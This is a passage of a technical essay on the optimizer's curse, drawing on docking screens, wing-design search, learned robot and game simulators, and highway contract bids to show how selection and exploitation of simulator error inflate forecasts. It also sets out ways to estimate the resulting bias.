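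The correlation can be low at the top of the ranking even when rare, large errors have not filled the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it also goes to zero with normal errors, though very slowly. In the wing example without artifacts, the correlation is 0.71 among all wings and only 0.25 among the top 0.1%. It is lower in the top group because scores there differ so little, but the highest-scoring wing is still the best choice.

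Both sets of results assume that the error is independent of true performance, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say seems to be violated in practice. Without independence, the outcome can be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true performance but has its thickest tail among the worst candidates. As selection gets stronger, the true performance of the selected candidates falls without limit. A surrogate whose largest errors are on the worst wing designs has this problem to some extent.

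The theorems also describe a limit that no real search reaches. A finite set of designs has a largest error, so its errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. The wing artifacts don't meet even this looser definition because they are fixed at 15 points, which is why the winner's true performance starts to recover after 100,000 wings. In searches of the size a designer might run, the artifacts still considerably lower the winner's true performance.

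One check is to look at the distribution of scores, since light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues did this for learned models that score text, using 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 that a language model had written. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal. But if artifacts make up one candidate in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 has only a 26% chance of containing any. Kwa and colleagues recognized that sampling explores the extreme tail poorly, and also searched directly for text with very high scores.

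### Artifacts in drug docking

Drug discovery is a good test because chemists search enormous sets of molecules and then measure some of them in the laboratory. A docking program fits a three-dimensional model of a small molecule into a pocket on a protein, trying many positions and shapes, and estimates the energy of each fit. The estimate combines electrical attraction, close-range attraction and repulsion between atoms, and the energy needed to strip water from the molecule. The docking score is the lowest estimated energy among the fits, so a lower score is better. In one screen, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*) tried about 576,000 fits per molecule.

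True performance is how strongly the molecule binds in an experiment. Chemists report it as an inhibition constant, $K_i$, which is a concentration, so a smaller value means stronger binding. A hit is a tested molecule that binds more strongly than a chosen cutoff, and the hit rate is the share of tested molecules that are hits. Suppliers now offer billions of molecules that nobody has made yet but that they can make to order. A program can dock them all, but a laboratory can usually test only dozens or hundreds.

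Chemists docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of different sizes to see how the best scores depended on library size. Each tenfold increase in library size improved the scores of the top 5,000 molecules by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off at a billion molecules. The single best score improved faster than that in the largest libraries.

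When the chemists inspected the molecules at the very top, they found artifacts. For the dopamine D4 receptor, these were molecules bent into shapes that would require a lot of energy. For the σ2 receptor, the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip water from some molecules, and had modeled others with the wrong electrical charges or as the wrong tautomer (a form of the same molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place). When the chemists docked 1.3 billion molecules against σ2, over 98% of the top 100 were modeled as the wrong tautomer. Artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

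If 0.001% of molecules are artifacts, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If the artifacts outscore everything else and the laboratory tests the 100 top-ranked molecules, artifacts take up 10 of the tests with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one. The chemists also simulated this effect, with normally distributed scores for ordinary molecules and either an extreme-value or a uniform distribution for artifacts. In both versions, artifacts came to fill the top ranks as the library grew. The effect depends on artifacts scoring far above ordinary molecules, as the 3-point wing artifacts illustrate.

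The chemists can fix each flaw in the docking program once they have found it, but the flaws are hard to find before a screen. The artifacts differed from receptor to receptor, and they are too rare to appear in the usual checks. Before one of their screens, Rachman and colleagues tuned the program on 34 known binders and 1,690 similar molecules that they presumed would not bind. A set of that size has less than a 2% chance of including an artifact that occurs once in 100,000 molecules.

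The upward bend in the best score is a more useful warning, and it requires no laboratory tests. When scores are normally distributed, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises the best score by less than the one before. In the wing example with artifacts, going from 10,000 to 100,000 wings raises the best score by 5.3 points, whereas normally distributed scores would raise it by 1.5. A designer can look for such a bend by comparing the best scores in random subsets of different sizes, drawn from the scores already computed. A few truly exceptional designs would produce the same bend, so someone still has to inspect the top candidates or rescore them with a different simulator.

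### Evidence that larger libraries help

Experiments on AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, suggest that docking more molecules can help, although the σ2 result taken alone suggests it is a mistake. Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Library Size and Scale of Testing on Virtual Screening*, docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC and tested 1,521 of them. They compared the results with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, from which chemists had tested 44. The larger screen had about twice the hit rate and found stronger inhibitors.

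*Virtual screening. Validated*, by medchemash, reports hit rates of 22.4% for the larger screen and 11.4% for the smaller one, counting any molecule with a $K_i$ below 400 micromolar as a hit. When the comparison used 44 molecules from each screen, the larger screen's rate rose to 47.7%. The smaller screen had only five hits, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 5 to 24%, and the doubling in the overall rate could be chance. The screens also differed in how the researchers chose molecules, because they picked some in the larger screen by score alone.

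A later comparison is more convincing. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 13.2 billion molecules for AmpC inhibitors. The method docks a random sample and then repeatedly looks for molecules similar to the best ones so far, so it found most of the top scorers by docking only 27 million molecules. The researchers compared 187 tested molecules from this search with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the 1.7-billion-molecule screen. The larger library gave 27 inhibitors with a $K_i$ better than 13 micromolar and the smaller one gave 11, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The strongest inhibitor from the larger library was also almost four times as potent as the strongest from the smaller one.

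These results would be surprising if errors swamped true performance. Liu and colleagues found that hit rates and binding strength rose steadily as docking scores improved, for AmpC and in older data on the σ2 and D4 receptors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that, with thick-tailed errors, even a correlation of 0.9 between score and true performance justifies narrowing the candidates only to about the top half. That rule is much too pessimistic for docking, where scores correlate far more weakly with binding strength and yet chemists do well by selecting about one molecule in 100,000.

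The evidence from the cannabinoid-2 receptor is weaker. Rachman and colleagues docked a library of 7 million molecules and another of 2.6 billion. They found 6 hits among the 34 molecules they tested from the smaller library and 49 among the 290 from the larger, a hit rate of about 17% in both cases. They report that the larger library did better among molecules with high scores, and above all that it gave stronger binders. Its best agonist, a molecule that activates the receptor, bound over 14 times as strongly as anything from the smaller library.

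Selection also affects that last comparison. Even if the two libraries are equally good, the best of 49 hits will usually beat the best of 6, by about one standard deviation if the values are normally distributed. A fairer measure is the share of hits with a $K_i$ of 1 micromolar or better. This was 10 of 49 for the larger library and at least 1 of 6 for the smaller, which is not a clear difference. Rachman and colleagues acknowledge that 34 tests are too few. The two screens also used different receptor structures, one in the active state and one in the inactive state.

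The researchers ran a third screen, of 1.6 billion molecules, against the same active-state structure as the small library. It produced 16 confirmed hits from 151 tests, or 11%. But the program tried only a quarter as many fits per molecule, and the researchers followed up fewer than half of the promising results, so this doesn't show that the larger library was worse. We can't tell from the cannabinoid data whether larger libraries raise the hit rate.

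### Ranks and fractions

The σ2 and AmpC findings are consistent once we express each rank as a fraction of the library. Drawing on earlier screens against three proteins, Mailhot and colleagues report that the hit rate is highest around the top 1 in 100,000 molecules and that artifacts start to appear within the top 1 in a million.

| Library size | The top 100 as a fraction of the library | Molecules in the top 1 in 100,000 | Molecules in the top 1 in a million |
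|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 13.2 billion | 1 in 132 million | 132,000 | 13,200 |

A laboratory that always tests the top 100 will benefit at first as its library grows, because those molecules move into the range where hit rates are highest. Beyond about 100 million molecules, the top 100 lie entirely in the range where artifacts appear. The σ2 figure of 98% is for the top 100 of 1.3 billion, or 1 molecule in 13 million. Mailhot and colleagues instead chose their test molecules from the top 1 in 250,000, a pool of about 50,000 molecules.

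The same top fraction of a larger library contains the same mix of artifacts and real binders, but more of each. The extra molecules are valuable because chemists reject most high scorers for other reasons, such as resembling each other or a known drug. The pool of 50,000 for AmpC contained only about 7,000 distinct families of molecules. The same fraction of the 99-million-molecule library would have been about 400 molecules, so chemists who wanted variety would soon have had to accept worse scores.

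The wing example works the same way. In the million-wing search, the top scorer's true performance averages 28.5, while that of the wing ranked 200th averages about 30.0, because almost all the artifacts rank above it. The larger search is worth running as long as the designer is willing to build a wing other than the top scorer.

The point in the ranking where artifacts begin to dominate will differ between simulators and even between proteins. AmpC binds almost only negatively charged molecules, so chemists can discard all the others before testing. In the top-scoring group of 727 molecules from the screen of 1.7 billion, this filter removed less than 4%, and most of the removed molecules were artifacts. A chemist who had worked only on AmpC would have little reason to expect that 98 of the top 100 molecules for σ2 would be wrong.

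## Allowing for optimizers that steer toward simulator error

The calculations so far have assumed that the list of candidates does not depend on the scores, as when a chemist screens a whole library by docking every compound and sorting the results. Most design software searches instead, using the scores it already has to decide which design to try next. A screen finds a large error in a candidate's favor only by luck, but a search can steer toward one, because a small error in a design's favor leads the software to try more designs in the same direction, where the error may be larger.

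Gradient ascent is the simplest kind of search. The software calculates how the score changes with each design variable, moves the design a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes this as the most common way to optimize a design on a learned surrogate, and warns that it tends to exploit regions where the surrogate overestimates performance.

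### An illustration with 38 design variables

Suppose a designer starts from a wing with a lift-to-drag ratio of 25 and can change $d$ design variables. Let $x$ be the list of changes, with a total length of at most one unit. This invented example assumes that true performance and simulator error are both linear:

$$\text{true performance} = 25 + a\cdot x, \qquad \text{simulator error} = b\cdot x.$$

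The slopes in $a$ are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and those in $b$ have standard deviation $\tau$. The score therefore has slopes $g = a+b$, and the best-scoring design is one unit away in the direction of $g$. Its score is $|g|$ above the starting wing's. Since $|g|^2$ is a sum of $d$ squared slopes that each average $\sigma^2+\tau^2$, $|g|$ is close to $\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. On average, a fraction $\lambda = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of each slope is real and the rest is error, so

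$$\text{real gain} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

These are the formulas for screening with $\sqrt{d}$ in place of $m_n$. *WingBench* has 38 variables, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 6.2. For the best of 1,000 random directions the corresponding number is about 3, slightly below $m_{1000}$ because no direction can score higher than the gradient. The table uses $\sigma=\tau=2$.

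| Method | Designs scored | Winning score | True performance | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 40 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 3.0 |
| Random directions | 1,000 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 4.3 |
| Following the gradient | 40 | 42.4 | 33.7 | 8.7 |

The gradient search needs only 40 scores: one for the starting wing, one for a small change in each of the 38 variables, and one for the final design. A designer who applied the screening formula to 40 evaluations would expect an overstatement of about 3 points, roughly a third of the correct overstatement. Even the best of a million random directions is overstated by only 6.0 points. Finding a random direction whose gain in score is within 10% of the gradient's would take about 300 trillion tries.

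The gradient search also finds a much better wing. The ratio of overstatement to real gain is still $\tau^2/\sigma^2$, so in this example the designer should use the gradient search and distrust only the forecast of the wing's performance.

Testing the simulator on random designs would give little warning of the errors that a gradient search finds. For designs one unit away from the starting wing in a random direction, the simulator's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 points. Fewer than one such design in 100,000 has an error as large as 8.7 points, yet the gradient search typically ends at a design with an error of about that size.

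The performance of real wings is not linear in the design variables, and some variables matter much more than others. If ten variables accounted for nearly all of the slope, $\sqrt{d}$ would be only 3.2, about the same as the factor for a screen of 1,000 designs. In the linear example, stopping the search early would reduce the real gain and the overstatement in the same proportion. Stopping early is more useful when error grows faster than real performance as the search moves away from familiar designs. This is plausible for a surrogate, and Yang and colleagues found that their surrogate often predicts strong performance for unusual wings on which the flow simulation fails.

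### Measuring selection pressure

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which an analyst uses one data set to answer many questions. The answer computed from the data corresponds to the simulated score, and the answer for the whole population corresponds to true performance. Repeating a question on the same data doesn't remove the error, just as rerunning a simulator doesn't remove model error.

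*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews how the worst error grows when an analyst asks $k$ questions about $n$ records. It grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ if the analyst uses earlier answers to choose later questions. The first rate matches the slow growth of $m_n$, and the second is like the $\sqrt{d}$ growth in the gradient search.

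In one of Smith's examples, an analyst has 1,000 records, each with a random yes-or-no label and 999 random yes-or-no features. The analyst first checks how often each feature matches the label. By the formula for the expected maximum, the best feature will match about 55% of the time by luck. The analyst then builds a predictor that takes a majority vote of all the features that matched more than half the time. According to Smith, this predictor appears to be right 67% of the time, though on new records it would be right only half the time. Adding this one predictor raises the error from about 5 percentage points to 17, because the vote combines hundreds of small errors that all point the same way. The last step of the gradient search combines the errors in 38 slopes in the same way.

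Not every search produces error at the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate. An analyst can reach that rate by combining earlier answers in this way, but a real optimizer may combine them less effectively. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) notes that researchers had no comprehensive way to describe analysts between the two extremes. One approach is to count rounds, as in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), where a round is a batch of questions that do not depend on each other's answers. A screen has one round and the majority-vote example has only two, so a search with few rounds does not necessarily behave like a screen.

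Another approach is to measure how unusual the selected designs are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of their distribution from that of random proposals. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if random sampling would almost never produce the selected designs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for choosing the best of $N$ random proposals, which is 2.7 for 40 proposals and 5.9 for 1,000. In the wing example, the gradient search scores only 40 designs but ends in a region that only one random direction in 300 trillion reaches, so its divergence is at least the logarithm of 300 trillion, about 33.

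### When the model is accurate on average

A very accurate model can still lead an optimizer to a worthless design. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example that has one decision variable $t$, between 0 and 1. True performance rises in a straight line from zero at $t=0$ to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at $t=t_0$, then falls in a straight line to zero at $t=1$. The analyst has unlimited data without noise, from values of $t$ chosen uniformly at random, and fits a line through the origin. The least-squares slope is

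$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[t f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2},$$

where $f(t)$ is true performance. The fitted line rises all the way, so the optimizer chooses $t=1$. The predicted performance there is $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$ and the true performance is zero.

With $\epsilon = 1-t_0$, the mean squared error of the fitted line is $\epsilon(4-\epsilon)\,y_{\max}^2/12$, which approaches zero as the peak approaches $t=1$. For a peak of 100 at $t_0=0.99$, the root-mean-square error is only 5.8, and the line explains 96% of the variation in performance. The model predicts 99.5 for the chosen design, but its actual performance is zero. Choosing $t$ at random would have given 50 on average.

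Chance has no effect in this example, so a second model fitted to fresh data would be the same line. Using one dataset to choose the design and another to evaluate it would therefore not reveal the problem. The average error is small because only 1% of the data come from the region beyond the peak, but the optimizer picks a design from that region.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that problems with many variables have far more places where a model can be wrong. A more flexible model would also have detected the drop, so their second example uses a model that can represent the truth. People go to city A or city B, and their outcome is $bx$ in either city, where $x$ is a personal trait that averages zero. Almost everyone in the data went to B, so the data contain little evidence about whether the trait matters in A.

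The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep the estimates stable. The penalty splits the trait's effect into two halves, one that applies everywhere and one that applies only in B. The model wrongly predicts that people with a negative $x$ would do better in A. Sending them there has a predicted benefit of about $0.2b$ per person, averaged over everyone, but the true benefit is zero. New data would produce almost the same split. The example depends on A being rare, because the false benefit would disappear with enough data from A. A surrogate trained on very few wings of one type could have a similar error for that type.

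### Searches that find a simulator's weak spots

Robotics researchers noticed this problem long before they used learned simulators. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, optimized a two-parameter gait for a small four-legged robot, scoring each gait by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. In ten runs, the best gait averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the real robot.

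Because the design space had only two variables, Mouret and colleagues could map all of it. They ran 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulation had four main peaks, while the real robot seemed to have only one important peak. Gaits in one corner of the map scored well in simulation and very badly in reality. They relied on movements that the simulator modeled poorly, such as feet slipping on the ground.

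We would not have predicted such a large gap from the linear example, because $\sqrt{2}$ is only about 1.4. The number of variables matters less when the search can reach a region with very large error. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, so the simulator was useful in part of the space, but the optimizer had no information about which part.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that some disagreement of this kind is nearly unavoidable. Its candidates are policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, and each policy's score is the total reward it earns in the simulator. If the policies can vary continuously, an imperfect simulator will rank some pair of them in the wrong order, except in two cases: it ranks every pair correctly despite its errors, or all policies do equally well in the simulator or in reality.

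At each policy, the proof compares the gradient of the score, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest, with the gradient of true performance. If the two directions differ, some small change raises the score and lowers true performance. If they are the same everywhere, the simulator ranks all policies correctly. In the wing example with $\sigma=\tau$, the two directions are about 45 degrees apart, so many small changes raise the score but make the wing worse, although following the score's gradient still improves it.

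The theorem holds even among nearly optimal policies, but it covers only problems with finite numbers of states and actions. It does not imply that the wrongly ranked policies differ much, or that a search will find them. A second result limits the size of the disagreement. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the simulator's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most 0.001 in total, and the effective horizon is 10 steps, so the maximum total reward is 10. If one policy scores higher in the simulator and another scores higher in reality, the two margins cannot both exceed 0.09. Over 100 steps, where the maximum is 100, the limit is 9. Small errors per step therefore matter much more over long simulations.

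Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, observed the problem in a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight. Kieto trained a policy in a learned simulator of the game and tested it in the real game against the built-in opponent. The policy repeatedly rose to as many as about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six more rounds of training. None of the quantities Kieto tracked inside the simulator, including the policy's reward, followed the fall in real wins. Their correlations with real wins were all between -0.37 and 0.29.

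On its training data, the simulator predicted the right number of destroyed towers, an important step toward winning. But on games played by Kieto's final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. After Kieto retrained the simulator on the policy's own recent games, the ratio fell to 1.16. Kieto also trained policies in the same way in both versions of the simulator. Policies trained in the old version won 49.0% of real games, compared with 58.2% for those trained in the retrained version.

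Kieto also penalized the policy for moving far from the best one found so far in real games. This penalty prevented the collapse in a comparison with one run per setting. These remedies required many real games. The project used about 46,000, mostly to choose between policies. The results come from one game and one opponent, and the policy won only when it played one of the two sides.

### An audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot

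The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls exploitation of the simulator the central risk of training robots in learned environments. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined this risk for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's state a fiftieth of a second ahead from its last 32 states and joint commands, then uses that prediction as input for the next step.

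Singh rebuilt the simulator from its developers' published code and trained it on data from a 200-second recording of walking. To train a policy, Singh ran 4,096 copies of the robot in the learned simulator, 100 steps at a time, and updated the policy 500 times. Singh then tested the policy for 80 episodes in a separate, hand-built physics model, using the results as a proxy for true performance. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model. Singh tested only one robot with one gait on flat ground and ran no hardware tests, so we do not know how well the results would carry over to a real robot.

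Policies from three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 physics episodes, but in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators. These policies scored from 3.79 to 5.13, while a policy trained in the developers' released simulator scored 2.07 and fell in 10% of physics episodes. The scores are not strictly comparable, because only the released simulator subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

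The recording contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. Training also took the policies into unfamiliar states. The states and commands that the failed policies produced were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator. Singh describes this as model exploitation. But the lack of falls in the data can't be the whole explanation, because the released simulator also failed to predict all eight falls of its own policy that Singh checked.

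#### More accurate copies that gave worse policies

Singh next tried to improve the released simulator by training it further on data from the physics model, and tested 18 of the resulting copies by training two or three policies in each. On the measure of walking used, standing still scores 0.069, policies from the original simulator scored about 0.6, and the developers' policy scores 0.942. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15. Thirteen copies failed, although all 18 predicted the physics model more accurately than the original simulator did, both one and eight steps ahead.

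Most of the copies were more accurate only over short periods. Only 2 of the 18 had a smaller error at 100 steps, the length of a simulator run during policy training. Singh deliberately tested copies near the point where policies stopped walking, so 13 in 18 is not a general failure rate. Still, a designer who picked the three copies with the smallest error at either one or eight steps ahead would have picked three that failed.

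Singh does not know why the additional training made the policies worse. The policies may have exploited the simulator's errors, or the additional training may have increased the simulator's uncertainty penalty and so made walking less rewarding. The result is therefore better evidence that short-range accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality than that the optimizer's curse caused these failures.

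Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was a better guide. Singh ranked the original and the 18 copies by how well that policy followed its speed commands and by how uncertain the simulator was while the policy walked. These rankings correlated at about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. This was a secondary result, and the test may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original. The test also requires a policy that already works, which a team designing its first controller would not have.

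#### What the uncertainty estimates were worth

The released simulator makes five predictions at each step and uses their spread to estimate its uncertainty. During training, it subtracts this spread from the policy's reward to keep the policy away from states that the simulator predicts poorly. On recorded data, the spread was a good guide to which predictions were worst. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90.

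The predicted spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes at 100 steps were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal estimate. This is partly because the five predictions come from networks that share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The simulator also feeds the average of the five predictions back into all of them at every step, which keeps them from drifting apart. When Singh let each one continue from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation rose to 33%. The simulator may have been trained on these recordings, so the figures might be worse on new data.

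No single penalty weight can correct the spread at every prediction length, because the spread isn't always too small by the same factor. To cover 68% of outcomes, Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. A weight that suits one simulator also may not suit another. In a simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps of physics data, the five predictions disagreed more, and the same weight made the penalty larger than any reward for walking. As training continued, the average simulated episode shrank from 228 steps to one, because the policy earned more by ending the episode immediately than by walking. Singh traced part of the problem to mistakes in training the simulator.

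## Measuring the simulator's error on designs already tested

The formulas for overstatement need τ, the standard deviation of the simulator error, and λ, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. A designer can estimate both from designs that have a score and a test result. Suppose a team builds 30 wings, chosen at random from its candidates, and measures them in a wind tunnel. It can then take four steps:

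1. Subtract each wing's measured performance from its score. The average difference estimates the systematic bias.
2. Take the standard deviation of those differences as an estimate of τ. Noise in the wind tunnel inflates this estimate, so the team should measure a few wings twice and subtract the variance of that noise from the variance of the differences.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts measured performance from score. Its slope estimates λ.
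4. Check whether the highest-scoring wings lie as close to the line as the others do.

If σ and τ are both 2 points, as in the wing example, 30 tests give the bias to within about 0.4 points, τ to within 0.3 and λ to within 0.09 (one standard error each). The uncertainty in λ matters most, because it is multiplied by the winner's lead in the simulator. The best of 1,000 wings scores 9.2 points above average, so its real lead is 4.6 points, give or take 0.8. This forecast also assumes that the line holds at scores well above those of any wing the team has tested, since the best of 30 random wings usually scores about 5.8 points above average.

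### Why records of past winners mislead

Most teams have test results only for the designs they selected, because they built nothing else. Suppose a team's simulator has no systematic bias, but the team has always built the highest-scoring of ten wings, and those wings have fallen short of their scores by 2.2 points on average. The team concludes that the simulator is 2.2 points too optimistic and subtracts that from every score. This works for the next search of ten wings. If the next search covers 1,000 wings, the average overstatement is 4.6 points, so the corrected forecast is still 2.4 points too high. If a customer sends in a single wing to simulate, the correction makes its score 2.2 points too low on average.

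Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separate these causes by splitting the overstatement, which they call total bias, into two parts. Selection bias is the overstatement that would remain if the decision maker corrected every estimate before choosing the highest, and systematic bias is the rest. In their example of equally good options with estimates that are 0.5 too high on average, selection causes none of the overstatement with one option, 67% with four and 75% with ten. Selection can therefore cause most of the overstatement in a large search even if the same simulator's systematic bias causes most of it in a small one.

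They then simulated 100 decisions, each with three to ten options, and hid the true values of the options that were not chosen. The total shortfall was about 45 units. A systematic bias of 0.2 units per decision caused 20 of these, or 44%. The table compares two ways of recovering the inputs.

| Quantity | True value | Fitted to selected options only | Fitted to all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 3.00 | 4.01 | 3.00 |
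| Systematic bias | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation of true values, σ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation of error, τ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Share of shortfall due to systematic bias | 44% | 100% | 49% |

The method in the middle column treats the average error of the selected options as the systematic bias, so it always attributes 100% of the shortfall to bias, whatever the real cause. It also underestimates λ, at 0.65 instead of 0.80, because the selected options are more alike than the options in the full set they came from.

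The last column uses expectation-maximization, a standard method for data with missing values. It starts with rough guesses for the first four quantities in the table. It uses these to work out what each rejected option would probably have been worth, by removing the bias from its estimate and shrinking the result toward the average. It then recalculates the four quantities from the winners' measured values and the filled-in values for the rest, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Filled-in values vary less than real ones would, which would make σ too small, so the calculation also accounts for their uncertainty.

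If the team selected on score alone, and the candidates come from one population with independent normal errors, a line that predicts true performance from score is correct even when the team fits it only to winners. This is because a winner performs as well on average as any other candidate with the same score. The slope of the line is still λ. Multiplying the variance of all the scores by λ gives σ², and the remainder is τ². The line's value at the average score of all candidates gives their average true performance, and the difference between the two averages is the systematic bias. But winners' scores are bunched at the top, so the team must extrapolate the line far down to the average score, and the estimate of the bias can be poor.

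Both methods need the scores of the rejected designs, which teams often throw away. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö recommend keeping them. Without them, a team can also attribute bias to the wrong simulator. In a second simulation, with six types of option that had different biases and errors, fitting to the winners alone exaggerated the bias of every type, especially the least accurate ones. One type whose estimates were unbiased appeared to have the third-largest bias.

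### California's highway contracts

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö applied their method to 5,610 highway construction contracts that California's Department of Transportation awarded between 2000 and 2014. Contractors submitted 32,619 bids, and the department chose the lowest bid 86% of the time. The bid corresponds to a score, except that lower is better, and the final payment corresponds to true performance. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%.

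Contracts differ in size and in how much the bidders' costs vary, so the method needs some cases without any selection to separate τ from σ. There were 131 contracts with a single bidder. On these, the error had a standard deviation of about 13%, and the bids needed to be 2.7% higher to be right on average. Applying that correction to every contract gives the following division:

| Source of the overrun | Billions of dollars | Share | 95% confidence interval for the share |
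|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | 0.67 | 24% | 0 to 45% |
| Selection bias | 1.85 | 67% | 49 to 82% |
| Unexplained | 0.25 | 9% | 3 to 20% |

The interval for systematic bias is wide mostly because there are only 131 single-bid contracts. With an error of 13%, their average is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, which is nearly as large as the bias.

The division also assumes that the single-bid contracts are typical. A contractor that expects rivals has more reason to bid low and recover the money later, for instance by setting high unit prices on items that it expects the department to need more of. The single-bid contracts might not show this systematic bias, in which case the calculation would count it as selection. The model also treats bidders' errors as independent, even though all bidders on a contract price the same quantities of asphalt and concrete, which the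 department's engineers estimate. If the engineers estimate too little asphalt, every bid is too low, which causes an overrun but no selection bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö acknowledge this limitation and note that nobody can estimate the correlation between errors when each decision reveals only one outcome.

We would therefore treat the 67% as a rough estimate and not apply it to engineering. Bids are only loosely comparable to simulator scores, because competing firms choose their bids strategically, while one simulator scores all the designs without any strategy. The method is more transferable than the number, because a team can test a few designs without selecting them and use them in place of the single-bid contracts.

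Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also tried correcting the winning bids toward the engineers' cost estimates, which do not depend on the outcome of the contract. This would have reduced the overrun from $2.77 billion to $0.63 billion. The result is encouraging for forecasting, but it doesn't show what caused the overrun, because the correction would also reduce an overrun caused by strategic underbidding.

### Testing across the whole range of scores

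A team that can run more tests should spread them over the range of scores instead of testing only the top scorers. Choosing test designs by score does not bias the line that predicts true performance from the score, and a wider spread makes the slope more precise. If the 30 wings had scores spread evenly from 8 points below average to 8 points above, the uncertainty in the forecast for the best of 1,000 wings would fall from 0.8 points to about 0.5.

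Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, did this for the dopamine D4 receptor. They docked 138 million molecules and tested 549 from 12 bands of docking score, typically 35 to 40 per band. The bands ran from the best scores down to ones where most molecules fitted the receptor unconvincingly. They picked 444 molecules automatically by score and 124 by eye, with 19 on both lists. They looked for molecules that displaced more than half of a radioactive marker from the receptor.

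The hit rate was between 22 and 26% for scores of about −65 or better. It then fell steadily as scores worsened, to 12% at −54 and zero at −43, and remained zero in the two bands with even worse scores. Lyu and colleagues multiplied each band's hit rate by the number of library molecules in it, and estimated that the library contained 453,000 molecules that bind to the receptor, with a 95% interval from 188,000 to 1,035,000. A chemist who had tested only the top scorers would have seen a hit rate of about 24% and could not have told whether it depended on the score.

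The flat part of the curve is a reason for caution in step 4. Over the whole range, a better score clearly means a better chance of binding, but beyond −65 it made no visible difference to the hit rate. A single value of λ fitted to all 549 molecules would therefore predict gains among the best scores that the tests did not find. The evidence that this part is completely flat is weak, though, because with 40 tests an observed hit rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14 to 40%. The true curve could easily have a gentle slope there.

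*Structures of the σ2 receptor enable docking for bioactive ligand discovery* (2021) reports a screen of 490 million molecules. Chemists tested 484 of them, and the hit rate again fell smoothly as scores got worse. Rachman and colleagues also found that hit rates rose with better docking scores at the cannabinoid-2 receptor.

These curves can still fail for a larger search. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) places the plateau at scores of −60 or better for D4 and −55 or better for σ2. From the σ2 curve, a chemist would expect the top 100 molecules from the search of 1.3 billion to have as high a hit rate as any. But nearly all of them were artifacts of a kind too rare to be likely to show up in 484 tests.

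An optimizer that steers toward simulator error creates the same difficulty with far fewer candidates, as happened with Kieto's game simulator. So the tested designs should include some that the optimizer proposed and some from the general population.

### Correct rankings with wrong levels

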